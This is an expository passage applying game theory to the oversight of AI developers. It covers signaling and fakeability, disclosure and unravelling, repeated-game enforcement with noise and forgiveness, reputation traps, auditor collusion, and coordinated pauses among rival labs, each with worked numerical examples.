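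Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, takes the point about unintended signals further. "Beneficence signaling" is her term for all the ways developers can express that their technology and methods benefit society, including what they announce, what they visibly do and what they leave undone. Developers can't choose which of these others will treat as evidence. The paper offers a conceptual framework rather than a solved model, so it doesn't predict how often a given signal is honest. Its most useful idea is *fakeability*, or how easily a signal can be sent without the trait behind it. Passing a surprise inspection is more like a gazelle's high leap in front of a predator, which demonstrates the agility it would need to escape. Publishing ethical principles is easier to fake, more like the bright colours that a harmless frog can share with a poisonous one.

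Rosenstock also argues that a signal loses its meaning once people reward it, if a company can produce the signal without the conduct behind it. Delays are vulnerable to this. If praise for cautious companies led careless developers to raise their rate of delay from 10 to 30 per cent, while careful ones stayed at 40, a delay would raise an observer's belief that a developer is careful to only 57 per cent, instead of 80. An overseer is harder to game if it relies on several different signals and does not announce in advance how much weight it will give each, but honest developers then find it harder to know what the overseer wants to see.

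### Why silence can be bad news

A developer can also show its evidence. If an overseer can check a test result, the developer can hide it but cannot lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this kind of disclosure in 1981, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with cheap talk. In their models, the uninformed party comes to treat silence as bad news, through a process called *unravelling*.

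Suppose five developers score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and each wants outsiders to think its score is high. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume each scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and outsiders can infer that the silent one scored 10. Outsiders learn all five scores even though no law requires publication.

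This works only if outsiders know that the developer has a result to hide. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence reveals much less when they don't know this. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only half of developers have run the test. Those that score above about 41 will publish, and the rest will stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from developers that have no score. Out of 100 developers, about 50 are silent because they never ran the test and 21 because they did badly. If an untested developer counts as 50, the average score of the silent developers is 41, so a developer with that score gains nothing by either publishing or staying silent. An overseer can restore most of the pressure to publish by requiring developers to say whether they ran the test, even if it cannot make them reveal the score.

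Publishing can also be a burden. If the burden is equivalent to losing 15 points in the example with five developers, the developer with 30 no longer publishes, because it would gain only 10 points in exchange for those 15. Outsiders then cannot tell it from the developer with 10. Similarly, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) thinks developers' voluntary sharing of information with the US government will probably be insufficient as the burdens of transparency grow.

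Developers sometimes have a responsible reason to stay silent. One that finds its model can design a new kind of cyberattack, for example, should not publish the details. If careful developers stay silent in 40 per cent of cases for such reasons, and careless ones in 60 per cent because their results are bad, silence should lower an overseer's confidence that a developer is careful only from 50 to 40 per cent. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that developers and others who find a capability that could serve both attack and defence report it to a clearing house, which would pass the important reports to those who can prepare defences. Under such a scheme the public should read little into a developer's silence, but an overseer inside the scheme could still treat a missing report as a bad sign.

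Competition gives developers another reason for secrecy. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses a race in which developers trade safety against performance, and compares what happens when capabilities are unknown, private or public. Publishing strong results might lead a close rival to cut its own testing to catch up. Even a developer that cared only about safety might therefore keep strong results private, but a developer with bad results can give the same reason for withholding them.

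Sceptical readers also need to know whether a developer has reason to exaggerate its model's safety or its danger. The unravelling argument assumes that developers want to look safe. A developer that wanted its rivals to slow down, or that hoped to impress investors, might prefer its model to look dangerous, and outsiders should then doubt its alarming results more than its silence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines two competing labs that can share private evidence of danger but suspect each other of inflating the risk. A lab that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence it shares, and warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify them itself. An overseer with its own testing staff can check a warning more easily than a rival can, since it can ask for the complete results and repeat some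 of the tests.

Selective disclosure is harder to notice than silence. Rosenstock observes that companies routinely emphasise a product's good performance on one measure and omit its poor performance on related ones, and that most people regard this as normal business. The logic of unravelling suggests that outsiders should treat each omitted test as a bad result if they know the developer ran it. Redactions in an outside evaluator's report call for the same caution, since they may hide dangerous or embarrassing details.

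### Moves that nobody expected

Bayes' rule gives no answer when a developer does something that no type of developer was expected to do. If neither careful nor careless developers ever delay, their rates of delay are both zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The overseer must still conclude something if a delay occurs, and game theorists call that conclusion an *off-path belief*. Such beliefs can sustain an equilibrium. If developers think an overseer would take any delay as a sign of incompetence, none will delay, so an overseer who is wrong about what a delay means will never find out. Spence noted the same problem in job markets, where employers get no data on the kinds of applicants who never apply.

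Suppose every developer releases on schedule, and the overseer, who thinks each is equally likely to be careful or careless, trusts none of them. As before, a delay lowers a careful developer's payoff by 2 and a careless one's by 6, while being trusted would raise either's by 4. Then one developer holds back a finished model without giving a reason.

One approach is to treat the delay as a mistake. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that theorists should assume each player has a tiny probability of making each possible move by accident, and keep only the equilibria that survive such mistakes. Here, someone might have forgotten to file a form or misread a test. The overseer's belief that the developer is careful should stay at 50 per cent if careful and careless developers make such mistakes equally often, but fall to 25 per cent if careless ones make them three times as often.

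The alternative, *forward induction*, is to assume that the developer delayed on purpose and ask what it could have hoped to gain. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this into a test in 1987, the *intuitive criterion*. The overseer rules out any type that could not do better by delaying than by following the usual schedule, whatever the overseer concluded from the delay. A careless developer would earn at most 4 − 6 = −2 by delaying, less than the 0 it gets by releasing on time. A careful one could earn 4 − 2 = 2. The overseer should therefore conclude that the developer is careful and trust it. Once developers expect this response, careful ones will start to delay, and the old equilibrium, in which nobody delayed, no longer holds.

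The same delay leaves the overseer's belief that the developer is careful at 50 per cent under one reading and raises it to 100 per cent under the other. The second reading requires much more of both sides, because the overseer has to know roughly what a delay costs each type and the developer has to expect the overseer to reason this way. If a shortage of computing power has cut the careless developer's cost of delay from 6 to 3, that developer could earn 4 − 3 = 1 by delaying, and the intuitive criterion no longer rules out the careless type. An overseer that has not heard about the shortage would then wrongly trust a careless developer that delayed.

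A developer faces the same problem when it receives an agency's first order to suspend a model, with no explanation. The order may be a mistake. An official may have confused two versions of the model, or applied a rule that does not cover it. If so, the order is little evidence of how dangerous the model is, and the developer should ask for a correction.

If the order was deliberate, the developer can ask what kind of agency would have issued it. Suppose an agency values the developer's cooperation at 3. The downside of issuing an order is 1 for an agency with real evidence, because it can show the evidence to a judge in private, and 5 for an agency without evidence, because it would probably lose in court. Only the agency with evidence could gain overall, so the developer should take the danger seriously even without seeing proof. But if judges tend to defer to the government on national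 security, the downside for an agency without evidence might be only 2, so it could gain 1 by issuing the order. The developer then cannot rule out a political motive, and the agency's silence does not help the developer decide, since the agency might be silent because its intelligence is secret or because it has no evidence.

A developer that dismisses a deliberate order from an agency as a mistake may leave a dangerous model running while its lawyers contest the order. One that takes a mistaken order for a serious warning may withdraw a safe product and conclude that the agency is hostile. Suspending the model temporarily and asking the agency to confirm the order does less harm than either error. An agency that made a mistake can then correct it, and one that meant the order will repeat it. If the agency issues one order in 20 by mistake, and its mistakes are independent, it would make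 two in a row only once in 400 times. But an official who relies on the same misread test result will confirm the order just as firmly, so the developer should ask for someone else to review it.

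## Repeated dealings when each side can misread the other

The agency and the developer in the last example will meet again at the next release, so each has to consider how its answer now will affect what the other does later. Game theorists usually study this situation with the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect and each gets 1.

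Repetition can change this if the players care enough about later rounds. The *discount factor*, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It is lower if a player is impatient or if there may be no next round. Suppose each player threatens permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when δ is 0.5 or more.

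Axelrod (2000) notes in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that where permanent retaliation cannot sustain cooperation, no other conditional strategy can, because no other threat is as severe. Permanent retaliation is still a bad strategy to play. It came 52nd of 62 entries in the second of Axelrod's computer tournaments, where programs played the game against each other. Some opponents defected once to see what would happen, and they learned of the threat too late because the program could not announce it beforehand. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments. Its threat is milder, so it sustains cooperation only if the players are more patient. With these payoffs, δ must be at least 2/3, or the other player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation.

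### Cooperation between a firm and its regulator

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, applied the game to regulation. A firm cooperates by complying and defects by evading. An agency cooperates by enforcing flexibly, which includes overlooking trivial breaches and accepting a cheaper method that achieves the rule's purpose. It defects by enforcing every rule to the letter. Scholz illustrated the payoffs with two air-pollution cases in California, using the firm's annual cost and the annual cut in emissions as the payoffs for the firm and the agency. The figures for the two outcomes in which only one side cooperates were assumed.

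| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm −$2 million, agency 100 tons | Firm −$4 million, agency 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm −$1 million, agency 50 tons | Firm −$3 million, agency 75 tons |

In a single encounter, the firm evades and the agency enforces strictly, although both would prefer compliance with flexible enforcement (the top-left result). Scholz advises the agency to play tit-for-tat, enforcing strictly against firms that evaded in the last round and flexibly against all others. A firm then does best to comply if its discount factor, δ, is above 0.5. Scholz estimated δ at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on its cost of capital.

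In another of Scholz's examples, flexible enforcement that cut the firm's costs by 10 per cent lowered the required δ from 0.67 to 0.23. An overseer of AI developers could offer similar flexibility by letting a developer with a good record replace a prescribed test with a cheaper one that measures the same danger. The overseer would have to be able to judge whether the cheaper test does measure the same danger, since the developer gains most from flexibility if it can pass off a worse test as equivalent.

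The overseer also has to find out what the developer did. Scholz treats a round as lasting until the agency knows, so slow detection reduces the weight of future rounds. With an annual δ of 0.8, a two-year wait lowers the effective δ to 0.64 and a four-year wait lowers it to 0.41, which is below the 0.5 needed in the California example. A developer that expected a skipped internal test to go undiscovered for four years would therefore skip the test.

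### Escalating sanctions and lists of past violators

Tit-for-tat gives an overseer only two levels of enforcement. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1995; first published 1992) proposed a pyramid with many levels. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if the firm keeps resisting. It moves back down when the firm complies. An overseer whose only sanction is drastic will hesitate to use it for a minor breach, and the firm will know this. A range of sanctions lets the overseer respond to every breach in proportion. The European Commission could use its powers over AI developers in this way, starting with a request for information and ordering withdrawal of the model only as a last resort.

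Winston Harrington showed in 1988 how a regulator can gain some compliance even when the law limits it to small fines. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. Harrington's explanation was that regulators divide firms into an ordinary group and a target group, which faces more inspections and higher fines, and move each firm between the two according to its record.

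Suppose complying costs a developer 2 per release, the law caps fines at 3, and δ is 0.9. The overseer inspects 10 per cent of releases in the ordinary group and moves any violators it finds to the target group without fining them. In the target group, it inspects half of all releases, fines every violation it finds 3, and returns a developer to the ordinary group once an inspection finds it complying. The expected fine for violating in the target group is 1.5, which is less than the 2 that compliance costs. The developer still complies there, because that is its only way back to the ordinary group. Its expected total loss, counting from the current release, is about 5.9 if it complies now and about 6.8 if it waits one release.

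But the developer evades while it is in the ordinary group, so it complies on only one release in six, when it is in the target group. That is still more compliance than the overseer would have got by spreading the same number of inspections evenly, because the expected fine would then have been 0.5 and the developer would never have complied.

Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the result does not necessarily hold without those assumptions. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports that laboratory participants also responded less sharply to the two groups than Harrington's model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the puzzle, in which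 the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to gain more compliance in others. For instance, an AI overseer might overlook late paperwork from a developer that agreed to more thorough testing.

### When escalation fails

*Capture*, a regulator's dependence on the industry it regulates, can remove the threat of strict enforcement that makes cooperation work. In Scholz's table, strict enforcement gains the agency 25 tons whether the firm complies or evades. If flexible enforcement brought the agency political support that it valued as much as 26 tons, it would always be flexible, and the firm would always evade. An agency that fears accusations of favouritism may instead enforce strictly against everyone, and firms then gain nothing by complying beyond the minimum. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give public interest groups a part in the regulatory process. A group that can see how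 the agency treats each firm is harder to ignore than the general public, but a group that wants the product banned may push the agency to abandon flexibility.

Escalation also requires repeated encounters. Scholz cites a count of 1,515 workplaces per inspector at the US workplace-safety agency and 63 sites per inspector at California's dairy regulator, which had the more cooperative reputation. An inspector who visits a firm once in a decade can't respond to its last move. The few companies that build the most advanced AI models could be in contact with an overseer every week. But a meeting counts as a round of the game only if the overseer learns from it whether the developer complied. The overseer must also be able to act on what it learns. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what theories such as the pyramid can offer a regulator that can't move its staff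 and resources flexibly enough to adjust its inspections.

The threat at the top of the pyramid must also be credible. Suppose withdrawing a widely used model would do an overseer 30 units of harm, by disrupting hospitals and businesses and causing a dispute with the developer's home government. If the future compliance secured by punishing the developer is worth only 20 units to the overseer, it will not withdraw the model. A developer that knows this can ignore the threat, and perhaps the lower levels too if it expects the overseer to give up once fines have failed. Making withdrawal less harmful, for example by requiring large customers to have a replacement ready, would do more to make the threat credible than giving the overseer a stronger legal power.

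Firms may also see each escalation as a provocation. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) argues that success depends on whether regulators can bring the law into line with the moral views of those they regulate. This is a hypothesis, drawn partly from ethnographic studies of compliance, but it fits the American companies that see European enforcement as a trade measure and a second, larger fine as a second attack. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists several recent publications as evidence that the approach works, including a systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. Those studies are worth reading, but a list chosen by the theory's co-author can't settle whether escalation works on companies that reject the rule.

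### Mistakes, forgiveness and contrition

So far both players have seen each other's moves correctly and made the moves they intended. *Noise* is any error in acting or observing that makes compliance look like a violation, or the reverse. For example, a developer may lose the record of a test it ran, or an overseer may misread the record.

Noise does great damage to tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they alternate defections until a second error, which is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation. In the long run, both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, both defect in a quarter, and one cooperates while the other defects in the remaining half. Each player therefore cooperates only half the time and earns an average of 2.25 per round instead of 3. Molander (1985),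 in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that this decline occurs however rare the errors are, because rarer errors also take longer to end a run of retaliation.

Molander's solution, *generous tit-for-tat*, answers cooperation with cooperation but unconditionally forgives a fixed share f of defections. If f is too high, the other player will exploit it. A single defection gains that player 5 − 3 = 2 now. If it returns to cooperating in the next round, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − f and gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3(1 − f). For very patient players, defection is not worthwhile when this loss is at least 2, so f can be as high as one third. With δ = 0.9 the limit is about a quarter, because the retaliation comes a round later than the gain.

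If both players forgive a third of defections at random (a generosity of one third), most feuds end quickly. An accidental defection leads to an average of only two retaliations, and if each player errs in 1 per cent of its moves, each cooperates about 97 per cent of the time. An overseer could hardly let off a third of violators by lot without being accused of favouritism, but it could make each response a third milder than the violation that provoked it. If the developer did the same, a mistake of size 1 would draw responses of 2/3, 4/9 and so on, and the total harm would equal the average under random forgiveness.

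With *contrition*, a player that has defected by mistake cooperates while the other player retaliates, so the feud ends after a single retaliation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared contrition with generosity in tournaments and simulations. Generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition did even better against those that had. Contrition also restored cooperation without the risk of exploitation. For a developer, contrition might mean reporting a test it forgot to run and paying the fine without going to court.

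But contrition requires the player at fault to know that it is at fault. A developer that forgets a test usually realizes this, but an overseer that misreads a test result seldom does. If an overseer wrongly concludes that a developer skipped a test, it believes its penalty is justified, while the developer thinks it has complied and has nothing to be contrite about, so it sees the penalty as unprovoked. Generosity still helps because it doesn't depend on who made the mistake. If the overseer later discovers its error, it can show contrition by withdrawing the penalty and not treating the developer's protests as further defiance.

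Other results favour forgiveness, though they differ on how much. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that ordinary tit-for-tat does not win in the long run when players make random errors. In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1996) argued for more generosity when players deal only with their neighbours. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studied players that move in turn, as developers and overseers usually do. Among 26 simple strategies, the successful one retaliates once and then offers to cooperate again.

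Axelrod's tournaments may have made tit-for-tat look stronger than it is. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original programs. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and a program that behaved much like it but could break out of alternating retaliation won another 31 per cent. But the original entries suited tit-for-tat unusually well, and several lesser-known programs did well once noise was added.

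### Punishing on imperfect evidence

A forgiving overseer still has to punish often enough to deter evasion, and if its evidence is unreliable, it will sometimes punish a developer that complied. Suppose that evading gains a developer 2 in each period. The overseer's tests raise an alarm in 50 per cent of periods when the developer evades, and a false alarm in 10 per cent of periods when it complies. The punishment, which starts in the next period, costs the developer L in total, and δ is 0.9. Evading raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so it stops being worthwhile when

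0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) × L ≥ 2.

L must therefore be at least 5.6. A developer that always complies still faces a 10 per cent chance of this punishment after each period. This lowers its expected payoff by 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.6, or about 0.5 a period, which is a quarter of what it could gain by evading. Even a careful developer will leave the scheme if taking part is voluntary and worth less to it than 0.5 a period.

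At the smallest punishment that deters, the compliant developer's loss is

gain from evading × false-alarm rate / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The discount factor cancels out, because a less patient developer needs a larger punishment but also minds the future loss less. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.22, while raising the detection rate from 50 to 90 per cent would lower it only to 0.25. An overseer with money for one improvement may therefore help careful developers more by checking its alarms than by searching harder for violations.

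Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 for cartels. Cartel members agree to limit production to keep the price high, but each sees only the market price and not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a member cheated or that demand was weak. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, any price below a fixed trigger starts a price war of fixed length. No member cheats, and all of them know it, but price wars must still occur because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

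The same reasoning applies to a developer that gets 3 a period for complying and 5 for evading under flexible enforcement, and 1 under strict enforcement. With the alarm rates above, strict enforcement has to last five periods after each alarm to deter evasion. False alarms occur once every ten periods of flexible enforcement on average, so the developer and overseer spend a third of their time in strict enforcement even though the developer never evades. The overseer must punish even when it is certain that an alarm is false, because developers would stop complying if it excused alarms on the grounds that developers always comply.

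The overseer can reduce this waste by collecting more evidence before punishing. The title of *Test-then-Punish* (2026), a statistical treatment of repeated games, suggests the same approach. If the overseer reviews ten releases together and punishes only after three or more alarms, it will punish an always-compliant developer in 7 per cent of reviews and an always-evading one in about 95 per cent. But ten major releases may take years. A developer that knows it has reached the ninth release without an alarm can also evade in the last two without being punished, since at most two alarms can follow.

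Both sides of a cartel price war can see the price that started it, but an overseer may see an alarm that the developer cannot. The developer then cannot tell a deserved punishment from harassment, or know when the punishment should end. Private observations also weaken the overseer's reason to punish. Suppose each side has its own evidence about whether the other is cooperating, and each independently gets a false alarm in 10 per cent of periods. An overseer that sees an alarm while both are cooperating should expect, with 90 per cent probability, that the developer has seen none. If it punishes, the developer will probably take this as the first defection and retaliate. The overseer may therefore prefer to ignore the alarm, but developers who expect this will evade oversight.

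Publishing the evidence can turn private observations into shared ones, whereas it would be cheap talk if the overseer and developer merely told each other what they had seen. They could, for example, agree in advance on a test, a threshold and an outside body that announces the result to both. If the evidence must stay secret because it reveals a dangerous capability or an intelligence source, the overseer can still show it to the developer in confidence.

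### Reputation, good and bad

An overseer that deals with many developers can also avoid leniency because of what the next developer would conclude from it. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 how this can happen even when the dealings will end on a known date. Suppose ten developers release one model each, in turn, and each sees how the overseer treated those before it. A developer that evades gains 2 if the overseer lets it pass and loses 2 if the overseer punishes it. The overseer values each developer's compliance at 3 and loses 1 each time it punishes.

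If everyone knows this, the overseer will let the tenth developer evade, because there are no later developers to deter. It then has no reason to punish the ninth, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. The result changes if there is a 1 per cent chance that the overseer is a strict type that punishes every evasion. An ordinary overseer will then punish early evaders so that later developers take it for the strict type. The last developer will comply only if it thinks the overseer is at least 50 per cent likely to be strict. This threshold halves for each earlier developer, to 25 per cent for the ninth and 0.8 per cent for the fourth. A belief of 1 per cent is therefore enough to make the first four developers comply. With a hundred developers, the first 94 would comply.

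This gives an overseer some reason to keep inspecting as promised, even after years of finding nothing, as long as outsiders can see whether it does. It also suggests that an overseer should be most careful with its first few cases. But the value of a reputation depends heavily on the number of future cases, so an overseer with three or four developers has much less to gain from one than a tax office with millions of taxpayers.

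A bad reputation can also sustain itself. Levine (2021) analyses a trap in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps it. A developer that nobody trusts gains little by running an honest test, since outsiders will doubt the result. Levine finds that the trap disappears if the player is patient enough. A new company short of cash may therefore be more at risk than a rich one.

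In these models a player gains a good reputation by behaving well. Wolitzky's *Reputation in Markets* (2024) contrasts them with models of *bad reputation*, where concern for reputation leads people to put their effort into the wrong things. The standard example, from Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), is an honest car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others need only a tune-up, and customers can't tell which. They fear a dishonest mechanic who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic who replaces a worn-out engine looks more like the dishonest kind, so he is tempted to do a tune-up instead. Customers who foresee this stay away, so the mechanic's wish to look honest eliminates all the gains from trade.

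An outside evaluator of AI models could end up in the same position. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an evaluator is an alarmist who recommends delaying every model. The developer expects an honest evaluator to recommend delaying 20 per cent of models. One recommendation to delay raises the developer's belief that the evaluator is an alarmist to 36 per cent, and a second in a row raises it to 74 per cent. If developers stop hiring evaluators they think are probably alarmists, an honest evaluator that has just recommended delaying one model will be tempted to approve the next even if it is dangerous, which makes its approval of little use to anyone.

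*When is Reputation Bad?* identifies two conditions behind this result. Participation must be optional for customers, and every action by the expert that attracts customers must carry some chance of looking like the work of a bad expert. Voluntary evaluation meets the first condition, since a developer can hire a different evaluator or none. A law that made evaluation compulsory and took the choice of evaluator away from the developer would remove that condition. Ely and Välimäki also find that the parties can avoid the loss when all of them have long-run aims, which is a reason to prefer contracts that last for many releases. This remedy may not work, since *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* finds, in a model of markets for expertise, that the incentive to protect a reputation can be too strong unless both parties coordinate on very wasteful behaviour.

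Developers can suffer from bad reputation too. A careful developer may release a dangerous model on schedule because a delay would look like incompetence. An agency may likewise refuse a reasonable request from a developer it trusts because it fears looking captured. In all these cases, the player knows the right action but avoids it because an observer would probably misread it. Showing the observer more of the evidence therefore helps more than increasing the rewards for a good reputation.

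### What is different about AI releases

Repeated dealings can also involve other players. *Trust or Check?* (2026), for example, models users who decide whether to adopt or monitor an AI product based on its developer's past behavior. But any such arrangement works only if later rounds are numerous and valuable enough to outweigh the gain from evading now.

A developer may release several models a year, but only some are a large enough advance to make evasion tempting, and the overseer may have changed before the next such release. If a developer's annual discount factor δ is 0.8 and there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a new law, a merger or a change of government ends the relationship, the effective δ is 0.56. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent retaliation would still deter evasion, but tit-for-tat would not. The overseer must then choose between permanent retaliation, which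 a misreading will eventually trigger, and a more forgiving strategy that is too weak to deter evasion.

If every payoff grows by a tenth at each release, the future becomes more valuable and cooperation easier to sustain. But cooperation can fail when a single release is worth far more than those after it. With δ = 0.9, permanent retaliation deters a developer as long as evading once brings it no more than 21, compared with the usual 5. If a breakthrough model would bring 30, the developer will evade. When both sides know in advance which release will be the breakthrough, cooperation may collapse well before it. At the release just before the breakthrough, the developer has no future cooperation to protect, so it evades there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier release. Uncertainty about the date, or a small chance that the developer would comply whatever the gain, can delay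 the collapse.

Retaliation also comes only after a violation, when some harms may be irreversible. Suppose developers violate a rule at 10 per cent of releases and one violation in 100 causes irreversible harm. Over 50 releases, the chance of at least one such harm is about 5 per cent. Forgiveness is much riskier for violations that can cause such harm than for late paperwork. An overseer could require approval before release for the most dangerous models and keep flexible enforcement for the rest, but it would be relying on the same tests. At the error rates used above, it would hold back one safe model in ten and approve half of the dangerous ones.

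## Models with rivals, auditors, users and several overseers

The models so far have had one developer and one overseer. In practice, a developer that delays an AI system also has to consider rivals that may release theirs, and an overseer may rely on a hired auditor or share its task with other agencies. Adding these parties can reverse results from the two-party models. For example, a second overseer can slightly increase violations, and a safety requirement can make a product less safe.

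### When each developer waits for the others

Suppose three developers each have a finished model that may be dangerous, and each must decide at the same moment whether to pause or release. A pause achieves its purpose only if all three pause, since one released model is enough to cause the harm. Each developer's payoffs are:

| | Both rivals pause | At least one rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
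| Developer releases | 3 | 2 |

This is an *assurance game*, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as everyone else does. All three developers pausing is an equilibrium, because each gets 4 and would get only 3 by releasing. All three releasing is also an equilibrium, because each gets 2 and would get 0 by pausing alone, but every developer is worse off than if all had paused. If some pause and others release, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because any developer that pauses would do better to release.

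Pausing therefore requires a lot of confidence that the others will pause too. If each rival pauses with probability x, independently of the other, pausing earns 4x² on average and releasing earns 3x² + 2(1 − x²). Pausing is better only if x is above 82 per cent. With ten developers and the same payoffs, each would have to be 96 per cent sure that any given rival will pause.

If being the only one to release is worth 5 rather than 3, because the first company on the market wins most of the customers, each developer releases even if it is certain that the others will pause, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty for releasing of between 1 and 2 would turn this back into an assurance game, and a penalty above 2 would make pausing each developer's best choice whatever its rivals did. An overseer that can impose a penalty of only 1.5 still has to convince each developer that the others will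 pause.

Pausing together is easier if the developers decide in turn and can see each other's choices. The last developer will pause if the other two have. The second can foresee this, so it will pause if the first has, and the first can therefore pause safely. But if the first has misjudged its rivals, it gets 0 instead of 2, so pausing is worthwhile only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that both will follow. Pledging to pause if the others do is less risky, and some developers have publicly made conditional pledges.

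If three developers each pause only while the others do, someone has to check that all of them are pausing. If each developer watched both rivals and mistook a pause for a release 5 per cent of the time, at least one of the six observations would be wrong in 26 per cent of periods, and one error could be enough to end the pause. If all three relied on a single overseer with the same error rate, there would be only three observations, and the figure would fall to 14 per cent. The developers would also all see the same mistake, so they could ask for a second check before anyone released.

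### Overseers that duplicate or undercut each other

In the earlier inspection game, the overseer inspected 20 per cent of releases and developers committed violations in 10 per cent. Suppose instead that two agencies each suffer the full harm of 10 from an undetected violation, and an inspection by either protects both. Each is tempted to leave the work to the other. If they behave alike, each inspects about 10.6 per cent of releases. Together they still cover 20 per cent, with about one release in a hundred inspected twice. But violations rise to 11.2 per cent, because when an agency thinks the other may be inspecting, a violation must be more likely before its own inspection is worthwhile.

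The effect is much larger if each agency counts only the harm of 5 that falls on its own country. The violation rate then rises to 22 per cent. Making one agency responsible for inspections and for the whole harm would bring the rate back to 10 per cent.

Overseers can also undermine each other. Suppose a developer can choose among five auditors, each of which mistakenly approves 10 per cent of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can keep rejections private, it has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one auditor that will approve a dangerous model. Requiring all five to approve would stop this, but if each also wrongly rejected 10 per cent of safe models, 41 per cent of safe models would fail. Requiring developers to register every evaluation before it starts seems better than either approach, since the overseer could then count the rejections.

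Two governments may face a similar temptation. Both may prefer strict rules everywhere to lax rules everywhere, yet each may gain jobs and investment by having the laxer rules. Relocating helps a developer less when a rule applies to every model sold in a market, as the EU's does, because the developer would also have to stop selling there to avoid the rule.

### When the auditor sides with the developer

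Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* analyses a three-level relationship in which a principal relies on a supervisor to learn about an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that would harm the agent, and can hide the proof but not fake it. The agent may therefore pay the supervisor to hide it.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a required test, and a report to the overseer would cost the developer 8. The developer will pay up to 8 to prevent the report. They must disguise the payment, perhaps as a consulting contract, so assume it is worth only half as much to the auditor as it costs the developer. The auditor can gain up to 4 by staying silent, so the overseer has to offer at least 4 for a damaging report. If the penalty rises to 18, the necessary reward rises to 9. A larger penalty lets the overseer inspect less often if it can commit to an inspection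 rate, but it also increases the reward needed to keep the auditor honest.

The overseer loses from this even if nobody pays a bribe, because it must either fund the reward or weaken deterrence by reducing what the developer has at stake. Rewarding damaging reports is also riskier for AI than in Tirole's model, because evaluators must judge whether a test was adequate, and an auditor that earns 4 for an unfavourable judgement has a reason to make one.

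The developer often doesn't need to bribe its auditor, because the auditor wants to be rehired. If the developer chooses its auditor each year and each contract earns the auditor a profit of 0.5, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the auditor's future contracts are worth 4.5, which is more than the disguised payment. An overseer could remove this pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund, a change that researchers have tested in the field. The auditor's contract could still last for many releases, which helps against the bad-reputation problem, as long as the developer couldn't end it.

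### A safety floor for one company or two

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask which of the two should face safety rules. In their model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or *floor*, for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the general developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

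In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that matters to customers. The general developer brings the model to safety level s, which costs it s². The specialist raises the product to level t, which costs (t − s)², and the product earns revenue of t. If they split the revenue equally, the payoffs are

general developer: t/2 − s²

specialist: t/2 − (t − s)².

Without a floor, each company invests until one more unit of safety would cost as much as the company's half of the revenue it would add. Each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product's safety reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

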